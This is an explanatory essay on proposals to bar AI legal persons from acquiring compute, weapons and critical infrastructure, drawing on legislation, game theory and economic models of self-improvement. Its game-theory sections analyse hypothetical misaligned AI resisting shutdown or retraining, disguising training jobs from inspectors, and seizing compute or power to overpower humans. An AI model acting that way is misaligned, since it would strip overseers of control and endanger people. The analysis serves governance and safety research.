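# Barring AI legal persons from acquiring compute, weapons and critical infrastructure

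## What the ban would cover and what the law says now

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings and companies are legal persons. A company, rather than its shareholders, can own a warehouse, sign a lease and defend a lawsuit. AI systems are not legal persons. People and companies own them, as they own other software and machinery.

The scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems could usefully own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them to account, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on American legislation. A related argument is that an AI system with something to lose may prefer trade to conflict. But an AI system that can own property could also buy things that would help it overpower people.

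Under a proposed safeguard called an asset-class ban, an AI legal person could own property in general but not compute, weapons or critical infrastructure. An AI legal person is an AI system that the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and the processing time they supply. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, communications and transport.

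Compute is a concern because an AI system with enough chips might improve its own capabilities or build a more capable successor. It could also run more copies of itself. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founder strongly opposes rights for AI, argues in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) that copying separates AI from every earlier kind of legal person. A company acts at the speed of the people who direct it, whereas an AI system could become thousands of near-identical versions overnight. Weapons are a concern because they would let an AI system use direct force. Infrastructure would give it leverage, since whoever can switch off a city's electricity can make demands without owning weapons.

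An AI system can run without weapons or power stations, but not without compute. A ban on *using* compute would therefore abolish AI legal persons, so a workable ban has to cover something narrower, such as owning compute or using more than a set amount.

### Personhood comes in parts

The law has rarely granted all the rights of personhood together. In 1602 the Dutch East India Company gained the power to own property, make contracts and go to court as a single entity, which Brakel treats as the first modern case of corporate personhood. Companies still cannot vote, though. Single white women in the United States long had a limited legal personhood, and many of their rights passed to their husbands when they married. New York passed a law in 1848 that let married women own property; the Netherlands did not do so until 1956. Brakel distinguishes "thin" personhood (owning, contracting, suing)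 from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes political rights.

Some of those gaps in property rights were plainly unjust, but they show that the law has previously limited what legal persons can own. An asset-class ban would leave AI systems with thin personhood but no right to acquire compute, weapons or critical infrastructure.

AI systems currently have no legal rights. AI Frontiers notes that American law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else. Under any of these classifications, the system is a legal object, not a legal person. When an AI agent rents server time today, the legal customer is the person or company whose account it uses. A ban on AI systems acquiring certain classes of assets would therefore have no effect until a legislature or court allowed them to own something.

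### Owning, possessing, controlling and using

The drafters of such a ban must also choose which relation to an asset it forbids. At least four are possible, and in practice a legal person can have one without another.

| Relation | Compute | Weapons | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Holding title to the chips | Holding title to a stock of drones | Holding title to a power station |
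| Possessing | Housing another firm's chips in one's own building | Storing arms for a client | Occupying a substation as a tenant |
| Controlling | Deciding which jobs the chips run | Directing the security firm that owns the drones | Running the software that balances the grid |
| Using under a lease or service contract | Renting processing time by the hour | Hiring armed guards | Leasing capacity on a fibre network |

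A rack of chips may involve four parties: an investment fund that owns it, a hosting company that houses it, a cloud company that decides what runs on it, and a customer who pays to use it by the hour. A ban that covers only ownership would stop an AI legal person from taking the fund's role, but it could still be the hosting company, the cloud company or the customer.

Control is probably the hardest of the four to write into a statute, because it can rest on facts that no register records. A draft companies law from Argentina's executive branch, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), contains a fairly typical definition. Under article 25, a person or company controls another company if it has the votes to take ordinary decisions or choose most of the administrators, or if it exerts a dominant influence through its shareholdings or special ties to the company. Votes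 are easy to count, but whether a tie amounts to dominant influence is open to dispute. An AI system that manages a firm's purchasing, writes its code and advises its board might have a great deal of influence without owning any shares.

For self-improvement, access to chips matters more than owning them, because a training run gives the same result on rented chips as on owned ones. Ownership adds security, because an owner has no supplier who could cancel the contract or notice what the chips are being used for.

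### No AI property at all

A ban could avoid the drafting problem by giving AI systems no property rights at all. Four American states have passed laws to this effect. Idaho passed the first, House Bill 720, in 2022, denying legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities. The bill predates ChatGPT, and AI Frontiers reports that the public discussion was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee is the fourth. Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022.

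These laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights for them to remove. They are meant to limit judges, who can arguably make law in a common-law system and could some day recognise an AI system as a person if no statute prevented it.

Ohio's House Bill 469 belongs to a newer group of bills that deal with AI directly and in more detail. According to AI Frontiers, the Ohio bill and bills from Missouri and Wisconsin declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, holding corporate office, marrying, or bearing responsibility for a harm. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, defends the bill on religious grounds, holding that only humans bear the image of God. The bill had not become law by September 2026, and Ohio was not among the states with a ban in force.

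A major advantage of a property clause like Ohio's as a safeguard is that nobody has to define compute or infrastructure, because a system barred from owning any property is also barred from owning chips. The bar on holding corporate office goes slightly beyond ownership by also limiting control.

The personhood bans have limited reach, though, because they leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. AI Frontiers expects that somebody may try this. A human founder could register a company, hand its daily business to AI agents and let them order chips in the company's name. The company, which is a legal person, would own the chips and the AI system would own nothing, so the arrangement would not break the law. AI systems could therefore control a good deal of property even under a ban on their owning any.

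AI Frontiers objects for a different reason, that such laws are too blunt. They give up any good that legal incentives might do, and they may prove hard to repeal. It would prefer narrow prohibitions, such as bans on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. These are similar in form to an asset-class ban but have different targets. It also envisions judges cutting off compute to AI persons that break the law, which would make the loss of compute a punishment rather than a standing rule. It concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI system might accumulate wealth without any legal status, which no rule about ownership can rule out.

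### Ownership with no list of barred assets

The opposite approach is a law that allows ownership without barring any specific assets. The closest thing to a test case is Argentina's bill for a new companies law, which the executive branch sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. President Javier Milei promoted "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* the following month. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) described a company that AI agents could own and operate with no shareholders.

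Strictly speaking, the government's draft creates no AI legal person. The legal person is the company, and the AI agents remain its instruments. As is usual in company law, Article 1 begins with one or more persons who make contributions. Article 14 covers a company of any type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. Such companies would show how AI systems behave when they control a company's property.

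A more autonomous form is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose governance rules are partly or wholly in software and whose members may hold their stakes as digital tokens. Article 260 of the draft requires a DAO to have one or more human legal representatives, who deal with third parties and bind the company in acts that need human intervention. It does not require human administrators, although administrators make the decisions that representatives carry out. Under article 257, which fills gaps in the rules on DAOs, the representative need not sit on the administrative body and must follow its instructions. Representatives are liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law, the statutes or those instructions, so they are not liable for lawfully carrying out the administrative body's decisions.

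The promoter signs the founding document and sees the company through registration. The Next Web reported that a human promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. However, article 261 defines the promoter as a "persona", while article 260 uses "personas humanas", so another company could probably be the promoter. Under article 262, the promoter is liable for the debts of setting up and registering the company. Once registration is complete, the company takes over the debts that the promoter legitimately incurred for that purpose, and the promoter is released. After that, creditors can generally claim only against the company's own assets, unless a court disregards its separate legal personality.

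The draft's general provisions (articles 1 to 29) and its rules on simplified companies and DAOs (articles 248 to 265) do not bar companies from acquiring any particular kind of asset. A company that states no purpose may carry on any lawful activity (article 10), and companies may hold shares in other companies (article 24). Article 2 stops registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict what the law provides. An official could therefore hardly use a resolution to keep automated companies out of the chip market, and would need another statute. General laws on arms or electricity would presumably bind an automated company like any other, but these articles do not treat it as a more dangerous buyer.

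They do contain some protection against proxies, meaning people or companies that hold an asset on behalf of someone else. Articles 20 and 21 forbid hidden partners and people who lend their names, and make both liable without limit. A DAO must ensure that only members whose identity it has checked can acquire stakes, or it loses its registration. These rules reveal who holds the shares, but not whether a genuine human shareholder simply lets the software decide.

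A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, signed by one deputy, Marcela Pagano, starts from the question of who is responsible. Every automated company would need, at all times, a human compliance officer living in Argentina who is responsible for ensuring that the system operates lawfully and for duties to the tax office, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than thirty days, limited liability would lapse for debts that arose during the vacancy, and the administrators and shareholders who tolerated it would have to pay them personally. Automated companies above a size or risk threshold set by regulators would have to carry liability insurance, and all automated companies would have to keep records from which an auditor could reconstruct important automated decisions.

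Pagano's bill is also stricter about control. It counts as a beneficial owner any human who holds more than ten per cent of the capital or votes, or who has effective control by any means, through any number of companies and trusts. But it does not ban the acquisition of any type of asset either. Its article on risky activities lets the authorities demand capital, guarantees or insurance. The article names finance, health, construction and the custody of other people's assets, but not data centres, arms or power grids. Insurance compensates victims after an accident, but it would not stop an automated company from buying large numbers of chips.

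The public dispute over the government's bill has also centred on responsibility. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the bill removes the accountable human from a company's decisions. Milei replied that a defined legal category would give regulators a named structure to deal with, instead of software operating in the shadows of existing law. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that the Senate committee took the bill up again on 11 August. Nine days later, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the leader of the governing party's senators, Patricia Bullrich, announced a concession that automated companies would need a responsible person, human or legal. El Día concluded that this ruled out companies with no human participation, but the responsible legal person could be another company, which might also be automated unless the final wording forbids it.

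The bill had not become law by 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' criticism of it, and nothing suggests that it or Pagano's bill has become law since. Congress is meeting in special session in December 2026. Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) reported that the agenda has eleven items, including the 2027 budget and an incentive scheme for large investments.

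### Ownership with some assets barred

The asset-class ban lies between these designs. It lets AI legal persons keep the property rights that its supporters expect to encourage good behaviour, but bars them from acquiring the assets that worry others. The ban would require defining those assets, identifying buyers who use proxies, and deciding whether renting counts as acquiring.

American voters do not seem eager to let AI own property of any kind. In a June 2026 poll by Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, which Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. As reported, those answers concern rights in general, so they don't show how voters would judge a narrow property right that excluded chips, arms and power stations. They do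 suggest that the personhood bans would be easier to pass.

No AI legal person has yet been subject to an asset-class ban, so all the evidence about how one would work is indirect. It consists of formal models, statutes and court decisions, enforcement records, a natural experiment, market practice, case reports, and tests of AI agents. Much of it concerns how people and companies have responded to existing laws that forbid them to buy certain things.

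## What game theory says for and against the ban

The main argument for giving AI systems property rights comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) makes this argument about AI systems that can carry out long-term plans roughly as well as people can and are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ at least partly from what people want. The article does not propose a ban on owning particular classes of assets, but its model gives reasons both for and against one.

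### Conflict under present law

A company whose AI system pursues the wrong goals has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it. The police and courts would back the company because the system is its property. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist, since being shut down or retrained would keep it from achieving its current goals.

Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game between two players, humans and AIs, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are:

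| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other side does. The payoff is 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, but the order rests on assumptions, such as that it is better to attack than to have to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

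Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. A bare right not to be switched off does little better. It transfers value from humans to AIs, so AIs would doubt that humans would honour it once that meant giving up a lot.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Contract and property rights add trade as a third option. An AI might design a vaccine in return for processing time. Courts can enforce a contract like that, but no court could enforce a general peace treaty after one side had destroyed the courts.

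In the model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but the exchanges can be repeated. After 1,667 of them each side has earned more than 5,000, which is more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack. This makes the game a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes in which either both sides trade or both attack. Each side prefers to trade if it expects the other to, so rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it.

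This arithmetic leaves out discounting, the tendency of players to value later gains less than earlier ones, and that omission matters for the ban. Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, or carries a 0.06% chance that trade will end, the total never exceeds 5,000 however long trade continues.

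Second, they fix an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however long trade has lasted, as if an attacker forfeited everything it had earned. But an AI that had spent ten years buying chips would presumably still have them after attacking. If attackers keep their earlier gains, each side would rather attack once it expects fewer than 1,667 further exchanges, because those would be worth less to it than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation needs a game with no fixed end. A date after which the AI would no longer need humans would be such an end if both sides could foresee it.

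They also cite evidence from human affairs. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, but there was no consensus. This evidence is all about people, who can't copy themselves or buy hardware that makes them more intelligent.

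### When an AI outgrows trade

Salib and Goldstein worry that the rights could end the trading, because an AI could spend its earnings on compute, weapons or influence until it no longer needed to trade.

They sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system. A high-power system could defeat humanity at almost no cost or risk, and gains nothing by trading with it. A moderate-power system might win a war but might also lose, and it profits from trade. Rights make a real difference only to moderate-power systems, and they would increase the danger only if three conditions held together:

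1. The AI has moderate power when it receives the rights.
2. It can use the rights to increase its power meaningfully.
3. The increase is large enough to turn it into a high-power system.

Humans would have had some chance in an early war against such an AI, but would have none in a later one. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would probably reduce the risk overall. In their model, a moderate-power AI without rights attacks anyway, so at worst, rights delay the war. They also think the third condition would be very hard to meet. The AI would need cheap weapons that killed people, left resources intact, and worked too fast for the losing side to burn its crops or wreck its factories.

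An asset-class ban targets the second condition. An AI legal person could still become rich, but it could not directly turn its wealth into chips or arms.

Salib and Goldstein's explanation of why trade between humans and AIs might last gives another reason to keep compute scarce. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything may hire them if its own resources have better uses. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Piloting maintenance robots would take processing time away from that search, so the AI gives people something in return for looking after its servers, perhaps a vaccine formula. This works if chips are what the AI is short of, because people don't need AI chips to live. A ban on buying compute would keep the AI short of chips.

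This argument does not work if the AI is short of energy, which people also need. Such an AI would do better to seize the world's power production and let people go without. A ban that made electricity hard for AI systems to obtain could therefore backfire. It would be safer to stop them from owning power stations but let them buy electricity like any other customer.

### Duties of conduct and bans on owning

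As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to share copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to log what they use compute for. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the AI towards ungovernable power, because the usual measure, the harm done, would often be zero.

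Most of these rules concern conduct. An AI could own as many chips as it could afford, as long as it did not use them to improve itself unsupervised. The rule on weapons is closer to an acquisition ban, and an earlier summary in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) lists "buying weapons" among the acts the law could prohibit. Neither piece lists a duty concerning critical infrastructure.

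A duty of conduct covers more of the danger than the ban does. It applies equally to owned and rented chips, and to improvements from better software that need no extra chips. It also permits harmless uses, so an AI that looks for primes could buy a data centre.

A ban on owning compute is easier to check than a duty not to train a successor. An inspector can find a sale or a title deed without knowing what the chips are for. To enforce the duty, the inspector has to read the logs and decide whether a particular job is training a successor, and the AI has a strong incentive to disguise that job.

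The ban also takes effect earlier than a rule against self-improvement, which an AI can break only once it has the compute. A penalty for breaking that rule deters the AI only while courts can still enforce it. If the breach succeeds completely, nobody is left to impose the penalty, however carefully the legislature scaled it. A ban stops the AI at the purchase, when courts can still penalize it. A legislature could combine the two by banning AIs from owning chips and imposing a duty on how they use rented ones.

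### A worked example of preventive war

Salib and Goldstein use an example to show why both sides should prefer a bargain to a war. A war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%. Each therefore expects 40% from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both, so they can bargain over the 20% that war would have destroyed.

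They leave the example there. The extension that follows is not in their article. Suppose that the AI is about to buy enough compute to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90%:

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected share from war | 40% | 72% |
| Humans' expected share from war | 40% | 8% |
| Most that humans can get in peace | 60% | 28% |

After the purchase, the AI can expect 72% from war and will accept no less in peace, which leaves at most 28% for humans. Humans can expect 40% if they fight now, so they have reason to strike before the chips arrive, and an AI that understands this has reason to strike first. The AI might promise to keep accepting half, but nothing would enforce the promise once it was stronger.

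With these numbers, humans gain by striking early only if they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise above 75%, so smaller purchases would not give them a reason to strike. The threshold depends on how destructive the war would be. If the war destroyed a third or more of all resources, humans who started with even odds would not gain by striking early, however much they expected the AI's chance of winning to rise.

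A ban that kept the odds of winning a conflict from shifting toward the AI would remove humans' reason to strike first. The AI would benefit too, because without the ban it could not credibly promise to stay weak enough for humans to tolerate.

Political scientists call such a conflict a preventive war. Salib and Goldstein cite James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) for the logic: a declining power that waits will have to make large concessions later, so it attacks while it can win. Both sides may know the odds exactly and still fight, because the rising side cannot commit now to how it will act once it is stronger. Robert Powell's title, "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), refers to this difficulty. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as arguable cases.

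Salib and Goldstein use this logic to argue against giving AIs only a right not to be switched off. They argue that trade avoids the problem by making both sides richer, but whether it does depends on the size of the gains. In the extended example, if the AI's new compute also increased total resources by 43%, then 28% of the new total would equal 40% of the old one, and humans would lose nothing by waiting. But 28% is the most humans could get. If the AI bargained hard and left them with only the 8% they could expect from war, total resources would have to grow fivefold for them to lose nothing. Salib and Goldstein also oppose a right to self-improvement, because rapid gains in AI power could suddenly change the payoffs and make humans' other promises less credible. They therefore seem to concede that trade alone cannot solve the problem if power shifts fast enough.

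The same arithmetic counts against a one-sided ban. If humans went on buying chips and weapons while AI systems could not, the humans' chance of winning a war would rise, and a shift to 90% would give the AI, rather than humans, a reason to strike early. Salib and Goldstein want humans to strengthen their defences, for instance with a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. With such defences in place, the AI would still have much to lose from war, but it might see a large enough build-up as preparation for an attack.

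The calculation shows that a large enough shift in power gives a reason for war, but not which purchases would shift power that much. Nobody has measured how much a given number of chips would change either side's chance of winning, and how much compute matters to AI research is disputed.

### What the ban takes out of trade

Compute is also the payment Salib and Goldstein suggest for AI systems. In their example, humans offer an AI some compute, "to be used as the AI wished", in return for something useful. Compute is the obvious thing for humans to offer because they own all the computers at present.

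A ban would make peace less valuable to the AI. If it reduced the AI's gain from each exchange from 3 to 2, the AI would need 2,501 exchanges instead of 1,667 before trade was worth more than a surprise attack. The ban would hardly reduce the value of a successful attack, since the winner would take the chips anyway. An AI that could not lawfully get enough compute at any price would have another reason to take it.

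The amount of trade lost would depend on how the ban is drafted. If it covered only ownership, the AI could still be paid in rented processing time, which would preserve most of the gains from trade but also most of the AI's opportunity to improve itself. A ban strict enough to prevent self-improvement would also remove much of what an AI has to gain from peace, unless someone could separate the dangerous uses of compute from the rest.

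### Giving AI systems a stake in property

Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. His blog post *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, argues for letting AIs own property on grounds that would hold even if human labour stopped being useful. He starts with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He argues that they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

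AI systems that owned property would be in the same position. There would probably be many of them, with different abilities, and the weaker ones would expect newer models to make them obsolete. If the strongest systems robbed humans who no longer produced anything, the others would expect the same treatment later, so they would have reason to defend those humans' property. Assadi warns that AI systems without rights have a natural reason to band together against humans, and he points to the massacres that followed some slave revolts.

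An asset-class ban fits this argument badly. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that AI systems should be able to hold any kind of property that a human can. The ban would treat owners differently depending on whether they were AI systems, a division he wants the law to avoid. It would also give strong and weak systems a common grievance, because they all need compute to run. A cap on the compute that any single owner could hold, human or AI, would avoid this division, but it would also limit the large AI companies.

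Even so, an AI barred from owning chips could hold land, shares and cash, and would lose them if property rights collapsed. Denying a group some rights need not make its other rights insecure. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote in many elections, yet American courts enforce their contracts, and few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. A ban already in force when the first AI legal person appeared would take nothing from anyone, whereas confiscating chips that AI systems had lawfully bought would be much closer to the kind of seizure Assadi fears.

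Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, objected that chips are a more tempting target than land. Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, but an AI that seized another's computers could run more copies of itself on them. Assadi replied that computers are also easier to destroy, so AI systems facing seizure could wreck their own data centre. Under a ban, humans and their companies would own the computers an AI might want to seize, but they would also be the ones able to threaten to destroy them.

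Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly outgrows the economy, because an AI that needs nobody has no reason to protect anyone's property. He put the chance of an explosive, software-driven improvement in AI at 5 to 10%. In the AXRP interview he gave a similar figure for the risk of human extinction or enslavement if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These are personal guesses rather than results from a formal model. But a limit on compute would be most useful in the case he sets aside, where one AI outgrows the economy, if compute is what that AI would lack.

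### Compute for approved uses

One compromise would be to supply AI systems with compute only for approved uses. A data centre could run the search for primes in return for a vaccine, but refuse to train the AI's successor. The logs that Salib and Goldstein propose would help enforce this limit. The AI would keep much of the benefit of trade, and a supplier could cut it off if it broke the terms.

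The ban would limit how an AI could spend its pay, and would most disadvantage an AI whose plans depended on becoming more capable. The AI would also have to rely on a compute supplier that could stop its work at any time. An enforceable contract would limit that risk, which is a reason to combine restrictions on compute with a right for AIs to sue.

Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) instead proposes that an AI run an operating company inside a holding company that a human controls. The human keeps a veto and the power to shut the AI down. This needs no statutory list of barred assets, because the human could veto a purchase of chips or weapons. In Salib and Goldstein's model, however, the AI has a reason to attack because its owner can shut it down at will.

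Both arrangements need humans who will refuse a profitable sale, but the model treats all humans as one player. It can therefore show why humans as a group might want a ban, but not how many of them would help an AI get round it. An AI that wanted chips would look for one willing seller, or one person to buy on its behalf, and that person would keep the whole profit while everyone shared the risk. Salib and Goldstein notice the same mismatch in AI companies, which get all the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system while the danger of retaliation extends to everyone else. They also treat AI systems as one player, which is reasonable for identical copies that can coordinate but less so for rival systems, one of which might report another for buying chips illegally.

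## What economic models say about compute and self-improvement

A ban on acquiring compute would slow self-improvement only if self-improvement depends heavily on adding chips. Economists have studied the closely related question of whether AI systems could speed up AI research using existing chips. Their models count the compute that researchers use, whoever owns it, so the results apply only to a ban that also limits renting.

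### Research labour and experiments

AI research takes thinking and testing. Someone has an idea for a better way to train a model, and a computer has to try it out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat these as inputs to a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Research output F depends on compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L:

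F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and extra ideas are of little use without the chips to test them. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

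Suppose that the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed while labour grows. Output then rises by these multiples:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research labour is 0.5, adding labour alone can't more than double output, so limiting chips also limits research. If the elasticity is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour produces thirty times the output with the same chips.

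In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms and F is the amount of research input. The exponent φ is lower if good ideas get harder to find, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run, and those researchers improve the algorithms further.

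If the elasticity is above 1, this loop becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible on the historical evidence. If the elasticity is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

### AI labour runs on compute too

A company can add research labour by hiring people, but an AI legal person that does its own research has to run more copies of itself, which takes compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore model the number of AI researchers as proportional to the compute available to run them, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

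AI labour is already taking up more of the compute at AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A small compute allowance is therefore more restrictive than the table suggests. An AI that does all its own research on half the compute can run half as many researchers and half as many experiments. In this formula, halving both inputs halves output, whatever the elasticity.

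The elasticity matters later, as better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better software does not add compute for experiments, so labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed, as in the table. The AI could also add labour by hiring human researchers, because a ban on acquiring certain classes of asset would still let it make contracts.

### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

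Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will use much more compute per researcher. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used headcounts from a business database, rental prices for chips, and wages from financial statements, job adverts and salary websites.

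When they measured compute as raw processing, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that figure, a doubling of wages relative to chip prices would lead a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run it could support, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

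Both estimates reflect the same shift in spending from wages to compute. One uses the price of raw processing, which was becoming much cheaper, so companies seemed to be replacing labour with it. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models were growing so fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not easily replace the experiments.

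The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and may get better at it.

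Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the matter, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, a ratio of 1 to 3, and applied it to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but outsiders clearly know little about how the companies use their chips.

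*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes a post by Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, but pointed to American manufacturing, a loose analogy, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. If labour and capital have equal weights, that elasticity means unlimited labour could raise output to only about five times its original level.

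### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that if AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, and software could keep improving rapidly without more chips. Chan and colleagues estimate the speed of this process from historical returns to research. If those returns held up and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

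*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines partly automated research, with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI systems take over research tasks fast enough and the compute needed to run them falls fast enough. Without the efficiency gains, taking over more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly, and without further automation, the tasks that still need people limit progress.

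Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 needed for acceleration to continue. The second condition, on AI taking over tasks, is met by a much wider margin. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

The size of the compute stock does not appear in either condition. With a tenth of the chips, each step could take up to ten times as long, but progress would still accelerate if the conditions held. In this model, then, a limit on compute only delays progress. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, where a bottleneck seems most likely.

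Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that this would require AI research to become at least 15% more productive with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic engineers reported working four times as fast with AI, after a period in which the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is roughly 9% per point, below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect. They also expect the gain per point to rise, so their result applies to conditions up to mid-2026 and does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

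Compute matters much more in another model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that experimental compute is the only input limiting algorithmic progress. They track the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR of the longest task an AI system completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

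In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's compute projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they predict that models will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If models must complete the tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. An AI whose compute never grew would still improve, but more and more slowly.

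A test of one part of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with the same algorithms but varying training compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it does not test the assumption that labour is unimportant, which rules out a software-driven explosion from the start.

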